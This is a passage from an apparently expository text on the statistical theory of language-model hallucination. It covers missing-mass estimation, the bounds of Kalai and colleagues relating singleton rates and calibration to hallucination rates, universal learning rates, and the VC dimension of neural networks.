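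The singleton rate differs between kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what for lunch, and where, describe a lunch no other post mentions. But the title of a research article usually appears many times, since authors list it on their own pages and several indexes include it. The missing mass should therefore be large for lunches and small for article titles.

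We have to count different wordings of one fact as the same item. If the two sentences about the teacher use different words and we count them separately, six of the 20 sentences are singletons, and the resulting 30% estimates how often the next *wording* will be new, rather than the next fact. Developers of language models usually remove repeated text from their training data, which distorts the estimate even more. If all the sentences about each person were identical, removing the copies would leave eight sentences, each about a different person, and the estimate would be 100%. The singleton rate is a good estimate only if the corpus still shows how often each fact came up.

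Some texts resemble each other without stating exactly the same thing. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies the probability that a new item resembles one seen exactly k times, for any k ≥ 1 and any fixed notion of resemblance. Removing each example in turn gives an estimate of this probability too. With 100,000 examples and k = 1, the estimate's root-mean-square error is at most about 1.5 percentage points, even if an item resembles many others at once.

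*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) compares this leave-one-out method with using sample frequencies as probability estimates. Sample frequencies fail for the missing mass, because everything unseen has a frequency of zero, but they work for some other quantities for which leaving one out fails.

### How accurate the estimate is

Twenty sentences are too few for a reliable estimate. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate from n examples is about 0.61/n under the worst distribution. The typical error is then about 17 percentage points for 20 examples and less than 0.1 points for a million.

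It is harder to prove that the estimate is close to the missing mass with high probability. Replacing one example changes the number of singletons by at most two, so the estimate cannot fluctuate much, but the missing mass can. If sentences about Einstein make up 35% of the source but only one appears in the corpus, replacing that sentence can raise the missing mass by 35 percentage points. Such a corpus is very unlikely, because common items nearly always appear several times. McAllester and Schapire used this to show that, with high probability, the estimate and the missing mass differ by at most the order of (ln n)/√n.

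McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, removed the logarithm. They noticed that absences tend to offset one another, since a sample that misses one person has more room for everybody else. The missing mass therefore fluctuates no more than their bound for independent absences allows. Kalai and colleagues combine these results into one formula. With probability at least 1 − δ,

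|missing mass − share of singletons| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n).

For a million examples and a δ of 1%, the two differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, whatever the distribution.

A margin of 0.6 percentage points is too wide to be useful when the missing mass is only 0.01%. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can be accurate in relative terms for every distribution. They start with items of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and split each one after the first into two items, one three times as likely as the other. Suppose a sample contains every item down to one member of some pair, and nothing rarer. The sample does not determine whether the absent member is the more or the less likely of the two, and the missing mass is 7/5 as large in one case as in the other. Any estimator must give the same number in both cases,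 so it cannot be accurate in both. The probability of drawing such a sample is small, but it does not shrink to zero as the sample size grows.

The difficulty arises because few items have a probability near 1/n. Under a power law, where the frequency of the kth most common item is proportional to k raised to some negative power, there are always many such items and their chance appearances average out, so the Good-Turing estimate's error is also small relative to the missing mass. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) identifies which distributions allow this. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, and if the frequencies of facts do too, the singleton rate is a good estimate of the missing mass even when that mass is small.

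### Answers drawn after training

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to show that a learner must misjudge many statements about unseen facts. Their Lemma 1 extends the guarantee above to data with "I don't know" responses. The missing mass now means the probability that the next example states a fact no training example has stated. The proof treats all "I don't know" responses as a single item, whatever the question, and then applies the original guarantee. This changes the number of singletons by at most one. It changes the missing mass only if the sample contains no "I don't know" responses, which is unlikely unless such responses are very rare. For a million examples, the singleton rate is within 1.1 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability.

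Lemma 2 is about a classifier that judges whether a proposed answer to a question is valid. Its test cases are the mixture described earlier, half valid responses and half wrong answers chosen uniformly at random. In the Arbitrary Facts model, each correct answer is an independent random draw, so the training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn after training.

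Suppose the trained classifier accepts ten of the 365 dates for a person it has never seen, and we then draw that person's birthday uniformly at random. The classifier rejects the true date with probability 355/365, which is its error rate on true statements about that person. A random wrong date is equally likely to be any of the 365 when we average over the draw of the birthday, so the classifier accepts it with probability 10/365. The average of the two error rates is 1/2. The number of accepted dates cancels out, so a classifier that accepts none does no better, because it rejects every true statement along with the false ones.

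The classifier is therefore wrong about unseen facts half the time on average. Its total error averages at least half the missing mass, since it may also err on facts it has seen.

The lemma has to hold with high probability as well as on average, so no single unseen question may carry too much weight. Any question that did would almost certainly have appeared in training. With a million examples, the chance that some unseen question has a probability above about 1 in 50,000 is at most a third of 1%. The errors on the many remaining questions are independent and average out. Writing err for the classifier's error and sr for the singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

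2 · err ≥ sr − 6 ln(3n/δ)/√n.

When δ is 1%, the last term is 11.7 percentage points with a million examples and 0.5 points with a billion. If 30% of a million examples are singletons, the lemma guarantees an error of at least 9%, compared with 15% for half the singleton rate.

Neither lemma's proof uses the VC dimension, shattering or the growth function. Both proofs rest on the missing mass and the independence of the answers. Kalai and colleagues mention the dimension just before they define their model, as a reason to expect that arbitrary facts are hard to learn. The idea of leaving unseen labels undecided is related to the coin tosses in the lower-bound proofs, but those proofs use the hardest distribution for a given dimension, while Lemma 2 applies to any distribution of questions.

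Independence matters a great deal here. If a pupil's school class narrows their birth year to two of 80 possibilities, a classifier that knows the class can accept both years for a pupil it has not seen. For each such pupil, it accepts the true year and only one of the 79 false ones, so its error on unseen pupils is 0.6% instead of 50%.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, rely on a related condition from Kalai and Vempala, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. The school classes break this condition too, since they make two years much more likely than the other 78.

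### How fast the missing mass falls

If d facts are equally common, the expected missing mass after n examples is (1 − 1/d)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/d). For a million facts, it falls to 10% after 2.3 million examples and 1% after 4.6 million. Each further 2.3 million examples cut it by another factor of ten.

Uneven frequencies reduce the missing mass at first but increase it later, compared with equal frequencies. Suppose the frequency of each of the million facts is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most common comes up half as often as the first and the third a third as often. Word frequencies in a text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. After a million examples the missing mass is 15%, less than half of what it would be with equal frequencies, because the learner soon knows the common facts. But after five million it is still 5.6%, against 0.7% with equal frequencies,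 and reaching 1% takes about 18 million examples. The worst distribution would require 37 million, even though the VC dimension is a million in all these cases.

A list of facts may also have no practical end. Let the kth most common fact have a probability proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1 so that the probabilities can add up to one. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the facts whose probability is well above 1/n and probably missed those well below it. The rank K that divides them satisfies K^(−a) ∝ 1/n, so K grows as n^(1/a). The total probability of all facts beyond rank K is proportional to K^(−(a−1)). Substituting for K gives

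missing mass ∝ n^(−(a−1)/a).

| a | Missing mass falls as | Extra data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 100 billion times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |

When a is 2, the missing mass is about 0.07% after a million examples and 0.007% after 100 million. The million examples cover only about 1,380 different facts, and the 100 million cover about 13,800. In both cases, half of these facts appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala point out that under power laws, the share of entities that appear only once often stays constant as a data set grows. That is a share of the different facts seen, whereas the singleton rate divides by the number of examples, so it keeps falling along with the missing mass.

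### A learner that only memorizes

Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI had found that the error of large neural networks falls in proportion to n^(−β), with β below 1/2. Standard theory for models with a fixed number of parameters usually gives a β of 1/2 or 1. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner that could show the smaller values, and derived this power law to explain them.

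The model's inputs come from an infinite list of items, each with a fixed label. The learner remembers the labels it has seen and has no answer for a new item, which counts as an error. Its expected error is therefore exactly the expected missing mass. Because any labelling is possible, the family of labellings has infinite VC dimension, and no PAC guarantee exists for it. But if the item frequencies follow a power law with exponent a, the error after n examples still falls as n^(−β), where β = (a−1)/a. A suitable choice of a gives any β between 0 and 1, and β is below 1/2 when a is below 2.

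Even when the frequencies drop exponentially with rank, the error falls only as 1/n. Hutter shows that whenever infinitely many items have nonzero probability, the error is at least of order 1/n at infinitely many sample sizes. If some examples are mislabelled, the learner must take a majority vote over repeated sightings, which adds further error. For the small values of β seen in practice, this extra error shrinks faster than the missing mass, so the slow power law remains.

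In simulations with a = 2 and a = 1.1, the fitted values of β were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091. Hutter also used the first 20,469 words of a book, treating each different word as an item to memorize. More than half of the different words appeared only once. The learning curve was close to a power law for moderate n, but later the error fell faster because the learner eventually runs out of new words in a finite text.

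Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", and does not know whether the link between a and β holds outside it. Its main limitation is that the learner never generalizes from one item to another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts this model with learning from data generated by a hierarchy of hidden rules. It finds that if all the rules are equally common, a network's classification error stays high until the training set is large enough for the network to detect every rule, and then drops. Birthdays have no such rules to detect, and for them Hutter's learner is close to the best possible.

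### Endlessly many facts

Hutter's learner fails the PAC guarantee, yet its error goes to zero for every distribution. Both are possible because the distribution that gives a learner a large error changes with the number of examples. In practice the distribution stays the same while the learner collects more data. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study this setting in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. They call a family learnable at rate R if some learner's average error is at most C · R(cn) for every number of examples n, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution.

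"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that when some function in the family is right, only three rates are possible, apart from trivial families. As the number of examples n grows, the error can fall exponentially, it can fall in proportion to 1/n, or it can fall arbitrarily slowly. Thresholds on the real line have the rate 1/n. Any finite family has an exponential rate, including the family of all possible answers to a million yes/no facts.

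The exponential rate is consistent with the worst-case bound, which falls only as d/n, because the bound uses the hardest distribution at each sample size, and that distribution changes as the sample grows. A fact of probability 1/1,000 adds about 0.04% to the missing mass after 1,000 examples, but less than 0.00001% after 10,000. By then, facts with a probability near 1/10,000 contribute the most. For a fixed distribution, the exponential decline can still take a long time to start. If the rarest fact comes up once in a trillion examples, the decline may not set in until the learner has seen about that many.

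An endless list of arbitrary facts has the slowest of the three rates because, by Devroye's theorem, no rate holds for every distribution. The missing mass falls very slowly under power laws with an a just above 1, and even more slowly under some other distributions. If the kth fact has a probability proportional to 1/(k (ln k)²), the missing mass falls roughly as 1/ln n. Cutting it tenfold then requires raising the number of examples to the tenth power, from a million to 10⁶⁰. Developers can use the singleton rate to estimate how much is missing from the corpus they have, but they cannot guarantee what ten times as much text would achieve without assuming something about the frequencies of facts they have not seen.

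Infinite VC dimension alone does not make learning slow. Suppose there is one school of every size, and this year's prizewinners all attend the same school, though nobody knows which. The possible sets of prizewinners form a family of infinite dimension, because any combination of pupils in a school might have won and there is no largest school. But the first prizewinner in the data identifies the school, which leaves only finitely many possibilities. Bousquet and colleagues show that a family like this can be learned at an exponential rate. By contrast, learning one person's birthday leaves infinitely many possibilities for everyone else's.

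Their exact condition for arbitrarily slow rates can be described as a series of questions. Someone asks for the label of one input, then of two more, then of three more, and so on, and may use the earlier labels to choose each group. The rates are arbitrarily slow if the questions can go on forever with every combination of labels for the next group still possible. Arbitrary facts about people meet this condition because the labels already given don't rule out any combination for a group of new people.

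*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the same three rates are the only ones for any bounded number of possible answers, so the classification holds for 365 answers as well as for two. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the theory to noisy labels and to cases where no function in the family is right. Some families still require arbitrarily slow rates.

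## From unseen facts to false answers

Lemma 2 does not explain why a language model would make up a date. A classifier can fail to recognise a person's true birthday without producing a false one. A language model with the same gap in its training data could answer "I don't know", or it could repeat only statements it has seen. If the training text is true, neither kind of model ever hallucinates.

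Kalai and colleagues trace false answers about unseen facts to the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the training text. Texts usually state a birthday rather than say that it is unknown, and new texts keep stating birthdays that no earlier text contained. A model that never gives a birthday, or gives only those it has seen, therefore matches such text poorly.

### Using a language model as a classifier

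The proof starts from the problem of judging whether a proposed response to a question is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. This is the task in Lemma 2. Half of the test cases are again random wrong responses, and the other half come from the same distribution as the training text, which the proof assumes is error-free.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem, because it assigns a probability to every response. Let K be the smallest number of wrong responses to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and otherwise rejects it. Write err for the classifier's error, as before, and hall for the hallucination rate, the probability that the model's own response to a random question is wrong. Theorem 1 of Kalai and colleagues then holds for every base model:

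hall ≥ 2 · err − k/K − cal.

Here k is the largest number of valid responses to any question. For birthdays it is 2, the true date and "I don't know", so k/K is about 0.55%. The last term, cal, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's responses that have a probability above 1/K and the share of responses in the text that do. Anyone with samples of both can estimate it.

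The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting a wrong response. When the question comes up, the model generates such a response with probability above 1/K. The test presents it with probability at most 1/(2K), because wrong responses make up half of the test and at least K of them share that half. Each accepted wrong response therefore adds at least twice as much to hall as to err.

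The classifier also errs when it rejects valid responses. Let b be the share of responses in the text to which the model gives a probability of 1/K or less. The classifier rejects all of these responses although they are valid, which adds b/2 to err. By the definition of cal, at least b − cal of the model's own responses also lie at or below the threshold. At most k/K of the model's responses can be both valid and at or below the threshold, since a question has at most k valid responses and each of these has a probability of at most 1/K. So at least b − cal − k/K of the model's responses are hallucinations. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

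For example, suppose the texts always state a person's birthday, but the model has never seen it and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, so err is 1/2. The theorem guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

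The two models that never hallucinate are consistent with the theorem because of their cal. If texts answer 80% of questions and decline to answer the rest, a model that always answers "I don't know" has 100% of its responses above the threshold, while the texts have 20%, so its cal is 80% and the bound falls below zero. Theorem 1 also covers models that produce statements without a question. One that copies random training examples has a cal equal to the missing mass, provided there are more possible false statements than examples. But a large cal doesn't by itself prevent errors. A model that confidently picks one random date for each unseen person has a cal of almost 100% on those people and is wrong about nearly all of them.

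If "I don't know" is not an option and each question has exactly one right answer among C choices, the bound no longer includes cal. Kalai and colleagues show this by picking the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that the classifier accepts each response with the probability the model gives it. On average, rejecting true answers then adds hall/2 to the classifier's error, and accepting false ones adds at most hall/(2(C − 1)), so hall ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · err for at least one threshold. With two choices and an error of 1/2, as for the trigram model that cannot distinguish "her mind" from "his mind", the hallucination rate is at least 1/2.

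Theorem 1 does not depend on why the classifier errs. The information may be missing, as with birthdays, or the model may be unable to use it, as when it is asked to decrypt messages in a secure cipher. Suppose there are a million possible messages, and twice the model's error rate at recognising correct decryptions is at least 99%, where guessing would give 100%. Then the model's rate of wrong decryptions is at least 99% minus cal. The theorem also does not depend on the model writing word by word. The proof uses only the probabilities of complete responses, so it would apply equally to a model that composed each response all at once and never had to finish a sentence it had begun with "Adam Kalai was born on".

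### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The statistician A. P. Dawid introduced calibration in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast probability. A small cal is a much weaker requirement than calibration in this sense, because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible text the same probability has a cal of zero.

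Kalai and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss to explain why cal should be small after pretraining. Suppose the model gives 90% of its probability to responses above the threshold, but only 80% of the responses in the text are above it. Now multiply the probabilities of all those responses by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Up to a constant, the average loss becomes

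−0.8 ln s + ln(0.9s + 0.1).

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which equals cal. A slightly smaller s therefore lowers the loss. The minimum is at s = 4/9, where the responses above the threshold have 80% of the model's probability, the correct share. The size of the slope at s = 1 always equals cal, so a model with a sizeable cal can still be improved easily, and training should find that improvement.

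This argument assumes that the network can carry out the adjustment. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out that this is not obvious, because the adjustment changes the probabilities of whole responses, while a network controls only next-token probabilities. The paper proves that a model is calibrated, in a general sense, exactly when no improvement of this kind is available. It then assumes that base models are nearly calibrated, both on their training text as a whole and on each kind of question separately. The second assumption matters for birthdays because they are such a tiny part of all text that a model could be poorly calibrated on them while barely raising its average loss.

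The loss in the argument is also an average over all text from the distribution, not just the training examples. A model that copies its examples does well on them, but it gives every other true statement zero probability, so its loss on new text is infinite. Pretraining keeps cal small only if it produces a model that predicts new text well.

Some evidence suggests that it does. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. After reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the match was much worse. But the questions had only four options, so the test measured a related kind of calibration rather than cal itself.

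The word "calibration" has several meanings, so researchers can seem to disagree more than they do. Kalai and colleagues (2026) write that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want calibration to become a primary goal of training. They distinguish four types, including whether a model's outputs match a given distribution and whether its confidence reflects how often it is right. A model that answers "I don't know" about every unseen birthday is poorly calibrated in the first sense, because texts would often have stated a date, but well calibrated in the second, because it is unsure exactly when it lacks the answer.

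### The bound for birthdays

In the Arbitrary Facts model, Lemma 2 says that 2 · err is at least the singleton rate, sr, minus a term for sampling error. Putting this into Theorem 1 gives Theorem 2. Whatever the learning algorithm, with at least 99% probability over the draw of the facts and the n training examples,

hall ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − cal.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays and the singleton rate is 20%, so 20 million people's birthdays appear exactly once. The second term is 0.55 percentage points and the third is 1.46, so the model hallucinates at a rate of at least 18.0% minus cal. With 10,000 examples and the same singleton rate, the third term is 90 points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The bound rises above zero at about 330,000 examples.

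Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be much higher. They construct a model that stores every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in texts and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. Its cal is zero at every threshold, because all the dates for an unseen person have the same probability and so fall on the same side of the threshold. With at least 99% probability, its hallucination rate is at most sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√n, where L is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

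| Examples, with a singleton rate of 20% | Lower bound for any model, before subtracting cal | Upper bound for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The constructed model shows how good prediction leads to false statements. For an unseen birthday, no prediction does better on average than giving each date a probability of 1/365. If the model generates text from these probabilities, it states a wrong date 364 times in 365. Other calibrated models can do worse. A model that gave Einstein a random birthday too would also have a cal of zero, but it would hallucinate about everybody.

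Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem loosely when they say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts, and the hallucination rate weights each question by how often it comes up. In the earlier power law with an exponent of 2, half of the facts seen appear only once, but the singleton rate after a million examples is about 0.07%, so the theorem does not guarantee a hallucination rate anywhere near 50%.

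The theorem also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way. This assumption is fairly harmless for birthdays. If each date had ten equally common wordings, a question would have 11 valid responses and 3,640 wrong ones, and the ratio term would fall from 0.55% to 0.30%. In ordinary prose, some wordings are much more common than others, so a single threshold on the probability of a text no longer separates likely facts from unlikely ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore treats all wordings of an answer as one before measuring calibration.

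Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real training text to raise the hallucination rate further, since a model that matches its text will reproduce some of them. This is likely but not part of the theorem. Kalai and Vempala concede that real-world conditions missing from their idealized setting might lower the minimum rate. For instance, a model might hallucinate less when each document contains several facts.

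The assumption that facts are independent has a more surprising effect. In the earlier example, a pupil's school class narrows their birth year to two possibilities, and the later one is right two thirds of the time. A classifier that accepts both years has an error of only 0.6% on unseen pupils, so Theorem 1 guarantees no minimum error rate for the model. But a calibrated model states the later year two thirds of the time and the earlier year one third, so it is wrong in 4/9 of cases, or 44%. The bound does not reflect these errors because the test draws wrong answers evenly from 79 years, while the model's wrong answers all fall on the only plausible year among them. Partial knowledge reduces hallucination here from 99% to 44%, but it reduces the guaranteed minimum much more.

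### The earlier theorem

Kalai and Vempala had proved a bound of this kind in 2023, for models that write documents without a prompt and never say "I don't know". Each document contains at most one arbitrary statement, and all the training documents are true. They also assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that the training data make no unseen statement more likely to be true, or more frequent on average, than any other. With probability at least 1 − δ, they then obtain

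hall ≥ sr − Mis − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where R is the ratio of true statements to false ones and Mis is their measure of miscalibration.

For birthdays, R is 1/364. With a δ of 1%, the term 3R/δ is 82%, so the earlier theorem gives no useful bound at a singleton rate of 20%. Birthdays also do not quite meet its conditions, because knowing Ada's birthday rules out the other 364 dates for her. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by letting some unseen statements be up to r times as likely as the average, but this multiplies 3R/δ by r. The theorem is much more useful for facts with many more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. If there are a million falsehoods for each truth and the conditions hold exactly, 3R/δ is 0.03%.

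The proof bounds only an average, and converting that bound into a guarantee that holds with high probability introduces the factor 1/δ. The 2025 proof avoids this factor for birthdays by using the independence of the answers, as in Lemma 2.

Mis is a stricter measure than cal. To compute it, we group all statements to which the model gives the same probability. Suppose the model gives 200 statements a probability of 1/1,000 each. They are calibrated if real documents contain one of them 20% of the time, even if the same one appears every time and the other 199 are false. Calibration thus requires only that each group's total probability be correct. Mis is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and the group averages, and it is never smaller than cal at any threshold. The later theorem therefore holds with a smaller subtraction for miscalibration. *Tracing the Scientific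 Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, which uses the earlier theorem, notes that the strength of the calibration requirement depends on how finely one divides the statements into groups.

Kalai and Vempala measure calibration on facts rather than words, which helps explain why old language models were not known for hallucinating. Trigram models are naturally calibrated in their predictions of the next word, but they mostly produce gibberish, so they rarely produce plausible falsehoods.

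### Models that go beyond their data

Calibration can lead to hallucination, but Das and Srivastava show that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucinating. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If all the training statements are true, every hallucination is a new statement, so the hallucination rate cannot exceed the innovation rate.

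For the other direction, suppose there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, all equally likely to be true. Whichever unseen statement the model produces, it is true with a probability of at most one in a million. A model that gives any probability at all to unseen statements therefore almost certainly gives some to a false one. Writing F for the maximum number of true statements and U for the number of unseen ones, Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

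hall ≥ innovation rate × (1 − F/(δU)).

In the example, with a δ of 1%, the last factor is 99.99%. If 5% of the model's statements are new, it hallucinates at a rate between 4.9995% and 5%. The formula includes neither calibration nor the number of training examples. A model can spread its guesses over many dates or commit to one, but it has to stop guessing to avoid hallucinating.

Das and Srivastava also derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the missing mass, but without Kalai and Vempala's assumption about equal average frequencies, the bound is too weak to matter. It divides the missing mass by F + 1, where F is the number of true statements. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees is at most one in five million.

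The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned addition can correctly write "5,231 + 118 = 5,349" without having seen it. The theorem therefore applies to arbitrary facts, not to new statements in general. The framework also defines a fact as anything the source of the training text might contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never include counts as a hallucination.

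In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava trained six models on 2,350 customer reviews, each predicting a word from between one and six previous words. People labelled about 900 of the generated texts by whether they could be a review, and four language models judged the texts similarly. For every judge, the share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about facts, because the test rejects garbled sentences but not fluent reviews that make false claims.

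### When the true statements follow a pattern

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) ask what a learner needs to know in advance to say new things without hallucinating. The learner sees only true statements, as in a base model's training. Suppose it is told that one of two lists of 100 statements is entirely true, and that the lists share a single statement. If the training text repeats only the shared statement, the learner can't tell which list is true. If it must output one of two models, each drawing evenly from one list, it may pick the wrong model, which hallucinates 99% of the time. A learner free to output any model could choose one that only repeats the shared statement.

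More varied text does not always help. In another of their constructions, the statements are numbers between 0 and 1. Every number in one half of the range is true, and the other half has a very large but finite set of true numbers scattered among false ones. The text draws equally from both halves. Until some number repeats, examples from the two halves look alike, so the learner cannot tell which half is safe to generate from.

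The situation improves if the set of true statements belongs to a family of finite VC dimension and the learner may output any model. The papaya thresholds are again a simple case. If the least soft tasty papaya in the examples has a softness of 0.43, a learner can call a papaya of softness 0.52 tasty without risk of error, though it has never seen one of that softness.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a general method. The learner keeps every set in the family that contains all the training examples. It then considers only models that would hallucinate at a rate of at most ε whichever of these sets is the true one, and chooses the most informative. "Most informative" can mean, for example, the most likely to produce new statements. The true set is always among those kept, so the chosen model is safe. The double-sample argument shows that a number of examples of order

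(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

is enough for the source of the text to be, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the permitted models. The chosen model is then at least as informative as the source.

This theorem also covers the birthdays of a million people, which form a family of dimension one million, but here the learner has to memorize instead of generalizing safely as it does with thresholds. For an unseen person, each date is false in some of the sets the learner has kept, so a permitted model can give hardly more than ε of its probability to new birthdays. It can match the source only once the missing mass has also fallen to about ε, when it has seen nearly everything people talk about.

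Wu and colleagues prove that some families require on the order of d/ε examples. Their proof uses one common true statement and many rare ones, much like the earlier lower bound for classifiers. If the dimension is one million and ε and δ are both 1%, 2.3 million examples are too few for any learner that must produce new statements as often as the source does.

Their positive result is hard to apply directly. The method has no efficient algorithm, and no family of modest dimension is known to contain the set of all true statements. Developers are also limited to the models that a particular network can represent, and the example of the two lists shows that such a limit can make hallucination unavoidable. Wu and colleagues suggest that post-training with human feedback is one practical way to give a model knowledge about which statements are true.

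### Hallucination is not inevitable

None of these theorems implies that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that does not. It uses a database to answer a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's blog post, they also reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

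Theorem 2 can be read as a limit on how closely a model that never hallucinates can match the distribution of its training text. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, hall + cal is at least 18%, so such a model must have a cal of at least 18%. It has to depart from that distribution, for instance by declining to answer where texts would have stated a date. Pretraining discourages this departure, but post-training can encourage it if its scoring rules do not reward guessing.

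The theorems also don't explain why models hallucinate about facts that appear many times, such as article titles. Models often make up references, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers fined $5,000 for citing legal cases a chatbot had invented. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. Even a network with far more parameters than there are articles must also use those parameters to store everything else it has learned.

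## Storing facts: the capacity of the model

The learners in the earlier theorems could remember every example they had seen. A language model has to store what it remembers in a limited number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a second VC dimension matters. The possible birthdays of a million people form a family of dimension one million, which governs how many examples a learner needs. A neural network also defines a family, with one function for each setting of its parameters, and the dimension of that family limits what the network can represent. A network that can store any set of answers to a million yes/no questions shatters those questions, so its dimension must be at least a million.

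The VC dimension of the model's family is easy to confuse with that of the possible facts. In Mohsin and colleagues' bound on the hallucination rate, d is the dimension of the model's family, so a high-capacity model gets a weaker guarantee. The proof of their next theorem uses the dimension of the possible facts instead. Provided it remembers the dates it sees, a larger network does not need more examples to learn the same birthdays, though confusing the two dimensions might suggest that it does. Whether a network has room for a million birthdays or a billion, it has to guess the dates it has not seen.

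### What a network can represent

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between

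c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W,

where c and C are constants. The dimension can therefore be much larger than the number of parameters, and it grows with depth. For units that can output only a few fixed values, it is of order W log W however many layers there are.

The proof of the lower bound builds a lookup table. Suppose the table holds 100 yes/no facts about each of 10,000 people. The network has one parameter for each person, and the 100 binary digits of that parameter are the person's answers. The first layer selects the right parameter, and the later layers strip off its digits one by one until they reach the one asked for. In its simplest version, this network needs only 13,202 parameters and 503 layers to hold any table of a million answers. Like the sine rule, the network depends on parameters with many exact digits.

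Current language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can gather information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a simplified version in which each position attends only to the positions that match best. For texts of T tokens, it proves an upper bound on the VC dimension of order LW log(TW) and a lower bound of order LW log(TW/L), so the dimension grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Real transformers spread their attention over all positions, which makes them harder to analyse. For these, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the dimension of a fixed architecture grows no faster than T⁴, and that for some architectures it grows at least in proportion to T.

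### Networks that fit random labels

In the 2017 experiment, networks fitted random labels on pictures almost perfectly. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a network that can fit more than half of the 2ⁿ labellings of its n training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n/2. The double-sample bound then guarantees only that the network's error is at most 344%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

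A sharper bound that still depended only on the VC dimension and the number of examples would not explain why the networks succeed with real labels. Such a bound is the same for random labels as for real ones, and with random labels no network can do better than guessing on new pictures. The bound therefore cannot guarantee better than guessing with real labels either.

That success depended on regularities in the pictures. Arbitrary facts have none, so the earlier lower bounds still apply to them, whichever functions a network's training favours.

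### Counting in bits

Limited precision caps the VC dimension, as it does for the sine rule. A network that stores each of its W parameters in 16 bits has a VC dimension of at most 16W. At that precision, the lookup network with 13,202 parameters could hold at most 211,232 yes/no facts instead of a million.

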